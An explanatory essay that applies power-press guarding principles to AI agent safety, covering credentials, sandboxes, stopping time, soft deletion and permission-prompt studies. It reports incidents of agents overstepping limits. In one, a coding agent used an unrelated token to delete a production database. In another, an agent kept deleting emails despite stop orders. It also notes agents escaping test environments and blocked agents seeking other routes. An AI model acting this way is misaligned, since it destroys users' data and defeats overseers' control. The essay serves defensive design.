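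The designer first lists the people the agent affects, including those who never use it, and writes down what each of them values. The designer then restates each value as a possible loss, so privacy becomes a leak of private information. Next, the designer looks for behaviour that could cause each loss, decides which losses matter enough to prevent, and writes a requirement for each of those. Finally, the designer turns each requirement into a rule precise enough for ordinary software to enforce. For the calendar agent, one rule forbids emailing event details to anyone who isn't attending, and another requires emailing every attendee straight after each change.

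Doshi and colleagues propose software outside the model that blocks some actions, requires others, allows a third group without asking, and sends ambiguous or high-stakes cases to a person. The software intercepts each tool call before it runs, so the rules hold whatever text the model generates. To apply them, the software has to know which data is private and which tools can send it elsewhere. Each tool would carry labels with this information, through an extension of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

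In the bicycle shop, the owner might start with a customer who values privacy. The loss is that a stranger learns the customer's address, which happens when the agent sends an email containing data from somebody else's order. The owner therefore adds a rule that an email may include only data from the recipient's own orders. The owner would probably not have found this rule by looking at the email tool alone.

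The evidence for the method is still theoretical. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the calendar agent and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the program quickly found a sequence that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people. This shows that the rules are consistent and leave some useful work possible, but not that a designer will think of the right losses or that the labels on real tools will be accurate.

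The study also does not show how much less useful the rules make an agent. The researchers say they would accept a less useful agent in exchange for guarantees, but they did not run a real agent with and without the rules and count the tasks it finished. They chose an agent with one narrow job because precise rules are hard to write for a general-purpose one. The shop's agent, which handles everything from code to refunds, is somewhere between the two.

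### A token that reached too far

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs the bookings of car rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026 because a credential allowed much more than its purpose required. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. The company's founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a little over a day later.

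The coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes. It found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used a token from a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave permission to delete production data. In nine seconds, a single call deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

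The next morning was a Saturday, and customers arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later got the data back. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the customer has all of it again. Tom's Hardware also covered the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

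The two sides disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited and that each one gave complete control. Abdelwahab answered that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both have an interest in their version, but they agree that a token for managing domains could delete a database.

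A narrower token of the kind Railway describes might not have been enough, because those tokens differ in how much of the account they cover. The founder needed permission only to change domains, but a token limited to the production project, where the live domains presumably were, might still have allowed deletions there. The shop's owner should therefore check which systems each credential reaches, which operations it allows there and how long it lasts. An account that can read orders but can't change them is safer than one that can do anything to a single database.

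Whether a deletion could be reversed also depended on how it was made. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, and in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only the website. Nobody in the thread mentions an agent. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since extended the delay to deletions through the programming interface. An owner who rates a tool as reversible because actions on its website can be undone should check that this is also true of actions the agent takes.

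PocketOS had also given its agent written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation afterwards, the model generated a list of the rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An explanation generated after the event is poor evidence of what caused the call, but the instructions were in place and the deletion still went through. In the machine designer's order of preference, the rules were only a warning, and PocketOS needed to remove the hazard by giving the agent a credential with fewer permissions.

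### Separate test systems and sandboxes

The PocketOS agent was working in staging, but the token also worked in production. Labeling systems "test" and "live" helps people who read the labels keep them separate, but the separation holds for an agent only if no credential it can reach works on the live system.

For the bicycle shop, this means a second copy of the site with its own database and accounts, and a payment system that moves no money. The test database should contain invented customers, since a copy of the real orders would expose real addresses. Backups of the live database should belong to an account the agent can't use, so that one mistaken call can't delete them along with the data.

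A sandbox then limits the harm that the remaining actions can do. The agent's shell runs in an isolated environment that contains the shop's code and the test database. It has no access to the owner's other files, which might include an old token, and it can contact only the outside addresses that the work requires. If the agent deletes everything in the sandbox, the owner can create a new one.

Every sandbox needs some openings, as a press guard needs a slot for the metal. The agent may have to download a software library, for example. The owner can limit an opening according to what it gives access to, such as by allowing downloads from one library server and blocking all uploads. A credential placed inside the sandbox is also an opening. If it gives full control of the live database, the sandbox protects the owner's laptop but not the customers.

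### Six tools in the bicycle shop

The owner can now go through the agent's six tools. The ratings in the table are for the original setup, in which all the tools run under the owner's account.

| Tool | Worst outcome | Severity | Can the shop undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read code | Exposes passwords stored in the code | High | Partly, by replacing the passwords | Keep, and move the passwords elsewhere |
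| Write code | Introduces a fault in the checkout | Low until somebody deploys it | Yes, from the version history | Keep, in a separate copy of the code |
| Run shell commands | Anything the owner's account can do | Very high | Depends on the command | Keep, in a sandbox without live credentials |
| Deploy | Takes the shop offline or charges wrong prices | High | Mostly, within minutes | Limit to the test site; the owner releases to the live site |
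| Change the production database | Deletes or corrupts the orders | Very high | Partly; orders since the last backup are lost | Remove; provide limited reading and a narrow refund tool |
| Email customers | Sends false notices or private data to everyone | High | No | Remove; provide one fixed message about refunds |

The last two decisions replace a broad tool with a narrow one, much as factories give press operators tongs for clearing scrap. The refund tool is a small program that accepts one order number. It looks up the order, checks that the customer paid for shipping twice, and refunds only the second shipping charge. The program holds the payment system credential, which the agent can't read. After a refund, the program sends the customer a standard message that contains only details from that order.

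In the bad run described earlier, a faulty query led the agent to refund every order since March. With the new tools, the agent can make the same mistake and request the same refunds, but the program rejects refunds for orders with only one shipping charge. Customers who were really charged twice still get their money. The program could also be faulty, but its forty lines of code do only one thing, so the owner can test them far more thoroughly than they could test an agent that can act in many different ways.

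Abdelwahab recommends predefined tools for a similar reason, but also claims that they make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because the shop's agent had six defined tools from the start and still made thousands of wrong refunds through valid requests in the bad run. A defined set of tools limits the kinds of harm an agent can do, and the checks inside each tool limit the amount.

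The narrow tools also have to replace the broad ones. OSHA warned in its 1978 directive that press operators tend to put hand tools aside to feed the press faster, and the rule does not accept hand tools as a substitute for a guard. An agent that keeps its old database access may well use it whenever the refund program rejects a request.

Before changing anything, the owner can estimate how much work would be lost by comparing the new list with last month's requests. Suppose there were forty requests. Thirty-one could run as before, six would wait for the owner to release a change to the live site, and three would be impossible because they involved correcting the address on a live order. The owner could fix three addresses a month by hand, but if there were thirty, it would be worth writing a narrow tool for address corrections. If most requests needed free access to the database, the owner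 would have to keep the dangerous tool and rely on safeguards around it, like the stamping companies with pieces that no feeder could handle.

### When a blocked agent tries another route

A barrier that keeps people out of the path of a press's ram works until somebody moves it, because the press doesn't look for a way around it. An agent that is refused can keep trying different calls. In the PocketOS case, the agent ran into a credential problem, then carried out the deletion with a token from elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments. On this view, removing tools one at a time only changes the route to the harm.

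The objection is right about the ram, but a press guard also has to deal with the operator. Operators look for other ways in when they want to straighten a piece or keep up their rate, so the rule covers every direction from which a hand could come. An agent resembles the operator more than the ram. The analogy has limits, though. An operator's reach is known, and an engineer can measure every gap in the guard. Nobody can list every route through a company's computers, and an agent can try dozens of them within minutes.

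The owner can block a harmful action at the system where the harm would happen. Removing the agent's "delete" tool closes only one route, but if no account within the agent's reach has permission to delete orders, the database rejects the command from any tool, script or shell. The owner then doesn't need to list every route, but does need to know every credential the agent could find and what each one allows. PocketOS had created its domain token itself but did not know that the token could delete data. Searching the agent's files for tokens, checking what each one allows and cancelling any that nobody needs are therefore as important as removing tools.

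Restrictions can also create new hazards. Automatic feeders kept hands away from the dies but introduced new places to get hurt, and the press rule forbids a guard that creates a pinch point. Similarly, a narrow credential produces more refusals, and after each one the agent may try something else. The shop's tools should give it an easy way to stop, such as an error message explaining that the action is not allowed, with instructions to end the task and report the problem to the owner. This message is only another warning, so the missing permission is still needed to protect the orders when the model ignores it.

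## Checking whether a harmful action can be stopped in time

The shop's owner has cut back the agent's tools, but a few of the remaining ones, such as the refund program, can still do harm. For each of these, the owner needs to know whether anybody could stop a mistake after it has begun. Press engineers face the same question when they decide how far from the dies to mount the controls, and US law gives them a formula for that distance.

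### The safety distance

Suppose an operator presses both palm buttons, notices a crooked piece and reaches for it. If the buttons are D inches from the dies and the hand moves at v inches per second, the hand arrives after D/v seconds. The press needs T seconds to remove the hazard. The operator is safe if D/v is greater than T, so D must be greater than v × T. OSHA sets v at 63 inches per second (1.6 metres per second), which gives the minimum distance:

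D = 63 inches per second × T

If T is 0.25 seconds, D is 15.75 inches, and the employer has to mount the buttons farther away than that. The same calculation sets the distance between a light curtain and the dies.

The meaning of T depends on the clutch. On a part-revolution press, the hazard ends when the ram stops, so T is the stopping time. Engineers measure it with the crankshaft about a quarter of the way round, where the ram is near its top speed.

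A full-revolution press can't stop mid-stroke, so the hazard ends only when the dies have closed and left no gap for a hand. T is then the longest possible time between the trip and the closing of the dies. The clutch can engage only at certain points on the flywheel, and in the worst case one of these has just gone past when the operator trips the press. If there is only one point, the flywheel makes almost a full turn before the clutch engages, and the ram takes another half turn to reach the bottom. With n evenly spaced points, the wait is shorter:

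T = (1/2 + 1/n) × the time for one turn

A press that turns once a second and has one engaging point needs its buttons 94.5 inches from the dies. Four engaging points reduce the distance to about 47 inches, and turning four times as fast as well reduces it to about 12. A faster press is safer in this respect because the dies close before a hand can reach them. NIOSH therefore recommends full-revolution clutches only for presses with a short downstroke or a fast cycle.

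On presses where a light curtain also starts the next stroke, OSHA requires a more detailed calculation. T becomes the sum of the sensor's response time, the response time of the controls between sensor and brake, the stopping time of the ram, and twice an allowance for brake wear. The employer also adds a few inches for how far a finger can get through the beams before the sensor detects it. Suppose the ram stops in 0.20 seconds, the sensor takes 0.02, the controls take 0.03 and the wear allowance is 0.02. T is then 0.29 seconds, which requires 18.3 inches before the addition for fingers. The stopping time alone would require 12.6 inches.

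### How fast hands move

The figure of 63 inches per second is much less certain than the rest of the formula. Garnett, Davis and colleagues, in *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications*, trace it to an experiment that Löbl published in Berlin in 1935. He timed five men reaching from a pair of levers to a target on a simulated press. The fastest managed 1.58 metres per second, which people took to be about the limit for a human hand. OSHA adopted the rounded figure in 1974.

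NIOSH later tested 60 machine operators on a press simulator with palm buttons at waist and shoulder height. Twenty-eight percent moved their hands faster than 63 inches per second. The share was 40 percent among men and 12 percent among women. It was 79 percent among men under 31, but that group had only 12 men. The fastest hand reached 142 inches per second. At that speed it would cover the 15.75 inches in 0.11 seconds and be between the dies for 0.14 seconds before the ram stopped.

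These percentages are based on each operator's fastest of four reaches at each button height. Jensen, in *Two-Hand Actuator Placement for Power Press Operation*, reanalysed the data using all the reaches and found that about nine in ten were slower than OSHA's figure. The two results are compatible because many operators sometimes beat the assumed speed, but few do so every time. Jensen also pointed out that nobody knows how often operators reach in after starting a stroke, so neither percentage measures the risk of injury.

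Garnett and colleagues used motion-capture cameras to time 60 students aged 19 to 30 as they reached into a padded wooden frame. More than 95 percent moved no faster than OSHA's figure when they started from the lower buttons, but fewer than 10 percent did from the upper buttons. A hand on an upper button can drop straight towards the dies, while one on a lower button has to move back first. NIOSH had found that button height made no significant difference to whether an operator could beat the limit. The students risked nothing, so they may have moved faster than people would at a real press.

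The table gives the distance that each assumed speed would require on a press that stops in a quarter of a second.

| Assumed hand speed | Inches per second | Minimum distance in inches |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of students, lower buttons (Garnett and colleagues) | 59 | 14.9 |
| OSHA's figure | 63 | 15.8 |
| 95th percentile of reaches, lower buttons (Jensen) | 74 | 18.5 |
| 95th percentile of reaches, upper buttons (Jensen) | 84 | 21.1 |
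| 95th percentile of students, upper buttons (Garnett and colleagues) | 111 | 27.8 |
| Fastest operator (NIOSH) | 142 | 35.5 |

NIOSH concluded that using a single hand speed high enough to protect everyone would make palm buttons "practically useless" because they would have to be so far from the dies. Jensen explains that operators would have to lean forward on every cycle, and some with shorter arms could not reach the dies at all. NIOSH suggested that employers test their operators and, for anyone too fast for the buttons, consider a fixed guard, which works at any hand speed because it doesn't depend on timing.

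### The timing condition for an agent

When an agent makes a harmful tool call, the race is between the harm and whoever is trying to stop it. Somebody has to detect the problem, decide that it is one, and halt the action. The action can be stopped in time only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to halt < time to irreversible harm

with both sides measured from the moment the action begins. The three terms on the left roughly match the sensor, the controls and the brake in OSHA's detailed calculation. On a press they add up to a fraction of a second, because no person is involved. A person watching an agent usually takes much longer.

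One incident gives an idea of how long it can take to stop an agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete and to wait for her approval. The inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's record of the conversation and lost her instruction to wait. A screenshot in Willison (2026) shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what was going on, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It kept deleting emails throughout, and she then ran to the computer it was running on. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

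Yue was paying attention and decided within about a minute. Most of the delay recorded in the screenshot came from stopping the agent, because her messages had no effect on it. An owner who tests only how quickly an alert arrives would miss this delay. The left side of the condition has to include the time until the action has stopped, using a method that works.

The owner should also plan for a slow response, because the average is too optimistic. Jensen and Stobbe (2016) made the same point about hand speed in *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators*: if a press is set up for the mean speed and speeds follow a normal distribution, half the operators are faster. Suppose the bicycle shop's owner runs ten drills and stops the agent within 30 seconds in eight, but takes 40 minutes in the other two because the phone is in another room. The owner should then assume a response time of 40 minutes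 for any action the agent can take unattended.

### A database deletion and a mass email

The tools that the shop's owner later replaced illustrate the condition. Suppose the agent sends a command that deletes all the orders, and the database completes it in half a second. The owner, who is at the desk, needs 30 seconds: ten to notice an alert, fifteen to understand it and five to halt the agent. The deletion finishes 29.5 seconds before the owner can halt the agent, so even a very alert owner would be too late.

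A program could be faster. If it recognised and cancelled the command in 0.3 seconds, it would meet the condition with 0.2 seconds to spare. But a slow network connection could use up that margin, and even a slightly late stop would save nothing. The shop should hold a deletion like this until a person or a separate check has cleared it.

Now suppose the agent emails a false notice to all 6,000 customers at five messages a second, which takes 20 minutes. The first message becomes impossible to recall almost immediately, so the condition fails for that message. But stopping the agent after 30 seconds, when only 150 messages have gone out, spares the other 5,850 customers. If the owner took three minutes to stop it, 900 customers would get the notice, and if the owner took 40 minutes, all 6,000 would.

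Interruption is therefore good enough only if the shop can stop the mailing before it sends more wrong messages than it can tolerate. Sending 150 copies of a mistaken apology would be embarrassing but tolerable, while even one message containing another customer's address is a breach of privacy, so the shop has to hold the whole mailing before it starts if the messages could contain such an error. If the owner sets a limit of 20 wrong messages, the shop has four seconds to stop the mailing, which is enough time for a program but not for a person.

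### Delay, batching and soft deletion

An engineer who can't make a press stop sooner can move the buttons farther away, so that the operator's hand takes longer to reach the press. The agent's owner can similarly add a delay between a tool call and its irreversible effect.

The simplest way to allow time to stop a harmful action is to delay it. If the mail program holds every message in a queue for 15 minutes before sending it, an owner who needs 30 seconds to cancel a mailing can stop all of it. The delay matters little for a refund notice but would annoy a customer waiting for a password reset. It helps only if somebody or something checks the queue during those 15 minutes. A mailing that the agent prepares at 3:00 a.m. goes out at 3:15, so the shop might release messages only during working hours.

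Batching splits a large action into smaller ones with pauses in between. If the mail program sends 50 messages every ten minutes, an owner who stops it after 29 minutes has sent only 150, whereas an uninterrupted mailing would have finished by then. But the full mailing now takes about 20 hours. A quicker arrangement is to send one batch of 50, wait an hour for complaints and then send the rest.

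Grouping changes for review can also make a mistake easier to notice. Each refund looks normal on its own, but a reviewer who sees a list of 4,000 refunds can tell that something is wrong if the shop has only a few hundred double charges. Abdelwahab describes how Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS case, lets users collect changes to a project and inspect the differences before any of them takes effect.

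Soft deletion marks data as deleted and hides it, but erases it only later. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours, a delay that now also covers deletions made through its API. That is about 19,000 times as long as the call that deleted the PocketOS database took. *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) explains that the company made the change because a person hesitates before a bad command, while an agent goes straight on to the next tool call. Abdelwahab, who sums up the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast", reports that the company now delays deleting backups as well.

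A 48-hour window can still expire over a weekend. If an agent deletes a rarely used database at six on a Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed and the data is gone. PocketOS would have noticed sooner, because its customers needed their bookings the next day. The owner should choose a window longer than the longest time a loss could go unnoticed, which may be months for an archive of old invoices.

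Soft deletion also doesn't keep the shop running, because the orders are missing from the site until someone restores them. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the PocketOS outage lasted 30 hours. Soft deletion can't undo a leak either, since hiding the shop's copy of an address doesn't remove the copy in a stranger's inbox. The recovery window protects the data only if the agent's credentials don't let it shorten the window or erase the hidden copy.

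### Agents of unknown speed

Human hands are no faster now than they were in 1935, and researchers can measure how their speed varies. Agents have no such stable limit. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) introduced a service that runs an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times as fast as its standard service, generating up to 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports a gain of up to eight times for a newer model and notes that this shortens the wait between tool calls. These figures are all maximums and come from companies selling the service or its chips. But they show that an owner can make an agent much faster by changing a setting, with the same model and permissions.

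Faster text generation doesn't increase the number of tool calls in the same proportion, because the tools take time too. Suppose the shop's agent spends seven seconds generating each call and the tool takes one second to carry it out, so the agent makes about four calls in 30 seconds. If text generation becomes 14 times as fast, each cycle takes one and a half seconds and the agent makes 20 calls in the same time, about five times as many. A stop that takes 30 seconds would then allow up to 20 wrong refunds instead of four. The half-second deletion would take just as long, since its speed depends on the database, but the agent may reach it sooner.

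The owner could measure the current agent and leave a margin, as OSHA did with the hand. But a new model or speed setting might use up that margin, and several agents working at once would multiply the rate. Limiting the speed at the tool is safer. If the refund program accepts one request every ten seconds from all agents combined, at most three or four refunds can go through in 30 seconds, however fast the model is. Press engineers don't have this option because they can't slow down an operator's hand.

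Even with a limit at the tool, stopping an action takes time, and that time can grow without anyone noticing. OSHA requires a brake monitor on many hand-fed presses. The monitor checks the brake on each stroke and blocks the next stroke if the press has become too slow to stop for its safety distance. The shop could do the same with a small program that holds all refunds and emails whenever the alert system goes a minute without responding to a test message.

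## Two-hand controls and approval by a person

An action that is too fast to interrupt, such as deleting all the shop's orders, needs clearance before it starts. A person usually gives that clearance through a permission prompt. Many power presses also wait for a deliberate human action before every stroke, but the two-hand control on a press protects people very differently from a permission prompt.

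### What each requirement prevents

OSHA's press rule sets the distance between a two-hand control's palm buttons and the dies. It also has several requirements for the buttons themselves, each of which prevents a particular kind of accident.

The operator has to press both buttons at the same time. If one button were enough, the operator could start the stroke with one hand while the other was still straightening the piece. On a full-revolution press, the buttons only start the stroke. On a part-revolution press, the operator has to keep both hands on the buttons while the dies close, and lifting either hand stops the ram.

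Covers or raised rings keep a falling part or a stray elbow from pressing a button. The buttons have to be far enough apart that the operator needs both hands to press them. The employer must fix the buttons in place so that only a supervisor or safety engineer can move them, since moving them closer to the dies would shorten the safety distance.

After each stroke, the operator has to let go of both buttons before the press will start again. NIOSH explains that if one button could stay down, the operator could run the press with only the other. A separate antirepeat feature limits the press to one stroke each time the operator presses the buttons, so the ram can't come down again while the operator is reaching for the finished part. If a stroke stops partway, every operator has to release the buttons before it can continue. This keeps the ram from resuming while one person is still holding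 the buttons and another has reached in to see what went wrong.

When several people operate a press together, each needs a separate pair of buttons. The press strokes only when everyone is pressing both buttons, and a part-revolution press stops if anyone lifts a hand. The employer can switch off a pair that nobody is using, but not just one button of a pair, and the press must not run with every pair switched off.

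None of these requirements depends on the operator's judgement. The control keeps the operator's hands on the buttons, so it protects a tired, distracted operator as well as an attentive one. It can't detect a crooked piece, but it doesn't need to, because a crooked piece doesn't injure an operator whose hands are away from the dies.

A two-hand control protects only the people whose hands are on the buttons. It doesn't protect somebody who walks up to the press from behind, or a helper who steadies the far end of a long sheet, unless the helper has a second pair of buttons. A fixed guard would keep their hands out as well.

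### What a permission prompt depends on

A permission prompt also makes the machine wait for a person, but clicking "approve" doesn't move anyone out of danger. The prompt protects the shop's customers only if the owner reads the request, works out what it will do and refuses it when it is wrong. But the agent proceeds after any approval, even if the owner clicked without reading the request. The owner also has less at stake than a press operator, because if the agent sends a false notice, it goes to the customers, who have no control over the agent, just as the bystander has no control over the press.

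*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 agent products and finds that most request the user's approval for one command or tool call at a time. Some can request approval once for a whole session. Devin, a coding agent, requests approval for a plan at the start and for the finished code change at the end.

Prompts also tend to show a command rather than its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and lists uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of them. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the person approving it can't see what the script will do.

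Many developers admit that they don't read every permission request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners. Forty-eight percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent that they skim them and 21 percent that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to work faster. The true share of careful readers is probably lower, because people tend to overstate their diligence.

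Developers who review code carefully are not much more careful when approving agent actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. Warning people about the danger therefore seems unlikely to be enough.

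### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how many dangerous requests people miss, which surveys can't do. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

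Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, its automatic action check, on the same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, while the check blocked 937, or 89.0 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The check's blocking rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

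Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The counts for the other two combinations can be found by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check caught 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the check caught alone, but 76 points more than the testers caught alone.

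The testers were also worse at catching the commands that the check missed, where their review was most needed. They refused only 5.2 percent of those 116 commands, compared with 14.6 percent of the commands that the check blocked, probably because the missed commands looked more harmless to people too.

The experiment may have made the testers look worse than people at work. They had no code or customers of their own to protect, and they may reasonably have assumed that nothing bad could happen in an artificial environment. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't distinguish people who never read prompts from people who missed one. Testers who click quickly see more prompts, so the decline over a session may partly reflect their larger share of the later responses.

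Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the check refused in these sessions, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. In addition, the company sells the product that contains the check. These are reasons to doubt the exact figures, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too.

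The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, and the user sees it while still thinking about what the job should involve. The 39 percent shows that users are willing to refuse an agent when they have something they can judge, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, because people also reject plans when they would prefer a different approach.

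### When people catch more

Results were much better in independent experiments with fewer and clearer requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

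The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones and allowed 94 percent of those the job required. They seem to have judged each action partly by how much harm it could do. Thirty of them let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Reducing the number of prompts did not help by itself. In a second group, an automatic check handled eight harmless actions and left ten for the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9 percent of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the group that answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't contradict the decline that Anthropic found after 50.

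The content of the prompt seems to matter more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers each received 12 requests, half of which broke an instruction from the user. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a person can spot the problem only by knowing what is in the file and what the user said.

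Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

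Replacing a short description with a full log cut unsafe approvals by 22 points. Stating the effect cut them by another eight, but with only 20 people using each kind of prompt, that difference could be due to chance. People took about twice as long to answer the better prompts and refused slightly more of the safe requests.

Both experiments probably overstate how well people would do at work, because bad requests were common enough to give participants a reason to keep looking for them. Seven of 18 actions were unrequested in Yan's study and half the requests were unsafe in the other, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones.

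*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation, although it tested code review rather than permission prompts. In this laboratory study, 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden error that the automatic tests did not catch. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such errors. They fixed 12 of 24 when the error came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that one success is enough for people to relax.

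The participants also couldn't tell when they had missed an error. In 79 percent of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. An owner who feels sure that a request is safe may therefore be no more reliable than one who has doubts.

Scrutiny also appears to decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22 percent between the earliest tenth of each person's reviews and the latest tenth. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. The agents may have been writing better code by then, which would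 justify some of the extra approvals.

### The case for keeping a person

The 0.6-point gain is a good argument against asking a person about every command, but a weaker one against asking at all, because Anthropic's testers answered long runs of prompts about work that was not their own. People in the other experiments saw few prompts, with readable descriptions, and refused far more of the bad requests. An owner who answers a few prompts a month about the shop's own money may do at least as well, although real mistakes will be rarer than in those experiments.

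The owner may also know things that no software has a record of. Suppose the agent asks to refund 40 customers for a faulty batch of brake pads. The request is valid and matches the task, so an automated check would probably allow it. But the manufacturer told the owner yesterday that it had already paid those customers directly.

Another reason is accountability. Customers who lose money will want somebody at the shop to explain why, and an approval identifies the person who made the decision. This is fair only if that person had a real chance to judge the request. If the owner clicks through 60 prompts in an afternoon and then approves a 61st request that deletes the orders, the approval record mainly identifies someone to blame.

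Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its earlier article, it concedes that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for somebody who reviews every action carefully. Developers seem to agree, as Wu and colleagues found that 65 percent wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

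Human approval, in addition to an automatic check, is worth keeping for the few actions that could do serious and irreversible harm. Requiring it for other actions takes up attention that reviewers need for those few.

### Five rules for approvals

The requirements on palm buttons can't make anyone read a prompt, but several of them carry over to what an approval allows afterwards.

**An approval should cover one exact action.** In many setups the agent holds the credential while a person reviews the request somewhere else, so the agent could act without approval. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the credential to a separate program, which acts only if it finds an approval record that matches the exact item, the policy in force and the steps that led to the action. If anyone changes the item after the approval, the approval no longer counts.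 The record also includes the evidence the reviewer saw, which a log entry such as "Alice approved" does not.

**The agent should be able to use an approval only once.** This corresponds to the antirepeat feature on a press. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing an agent's permissions, in which a reviewer can issue a permit for one call with specific contents. The software uses up the permit just before the call runs, so the agent has to ask again if the call fails. A failed call may have done part of its work, and running it again could, for example, send a refund twice. Press operators similarly have to release their buttons before an interrupted stroke can continue.

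**An approval should never carry over to a similar action.** Anthropic found that its check often recognised a dangerous action but let it through because the user had said or approved something related. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. Bindschaedler and colleagues would let software reuse a decision if the new case matches the old one exactly under the same policy, and would have it write a new record each time. That could help a company with thousands of identical reviews, but a small shop gains little.

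**Prompts should be few.** Better prompts take longer to answer, so the owner can afford them only by asking for fewer approvals.

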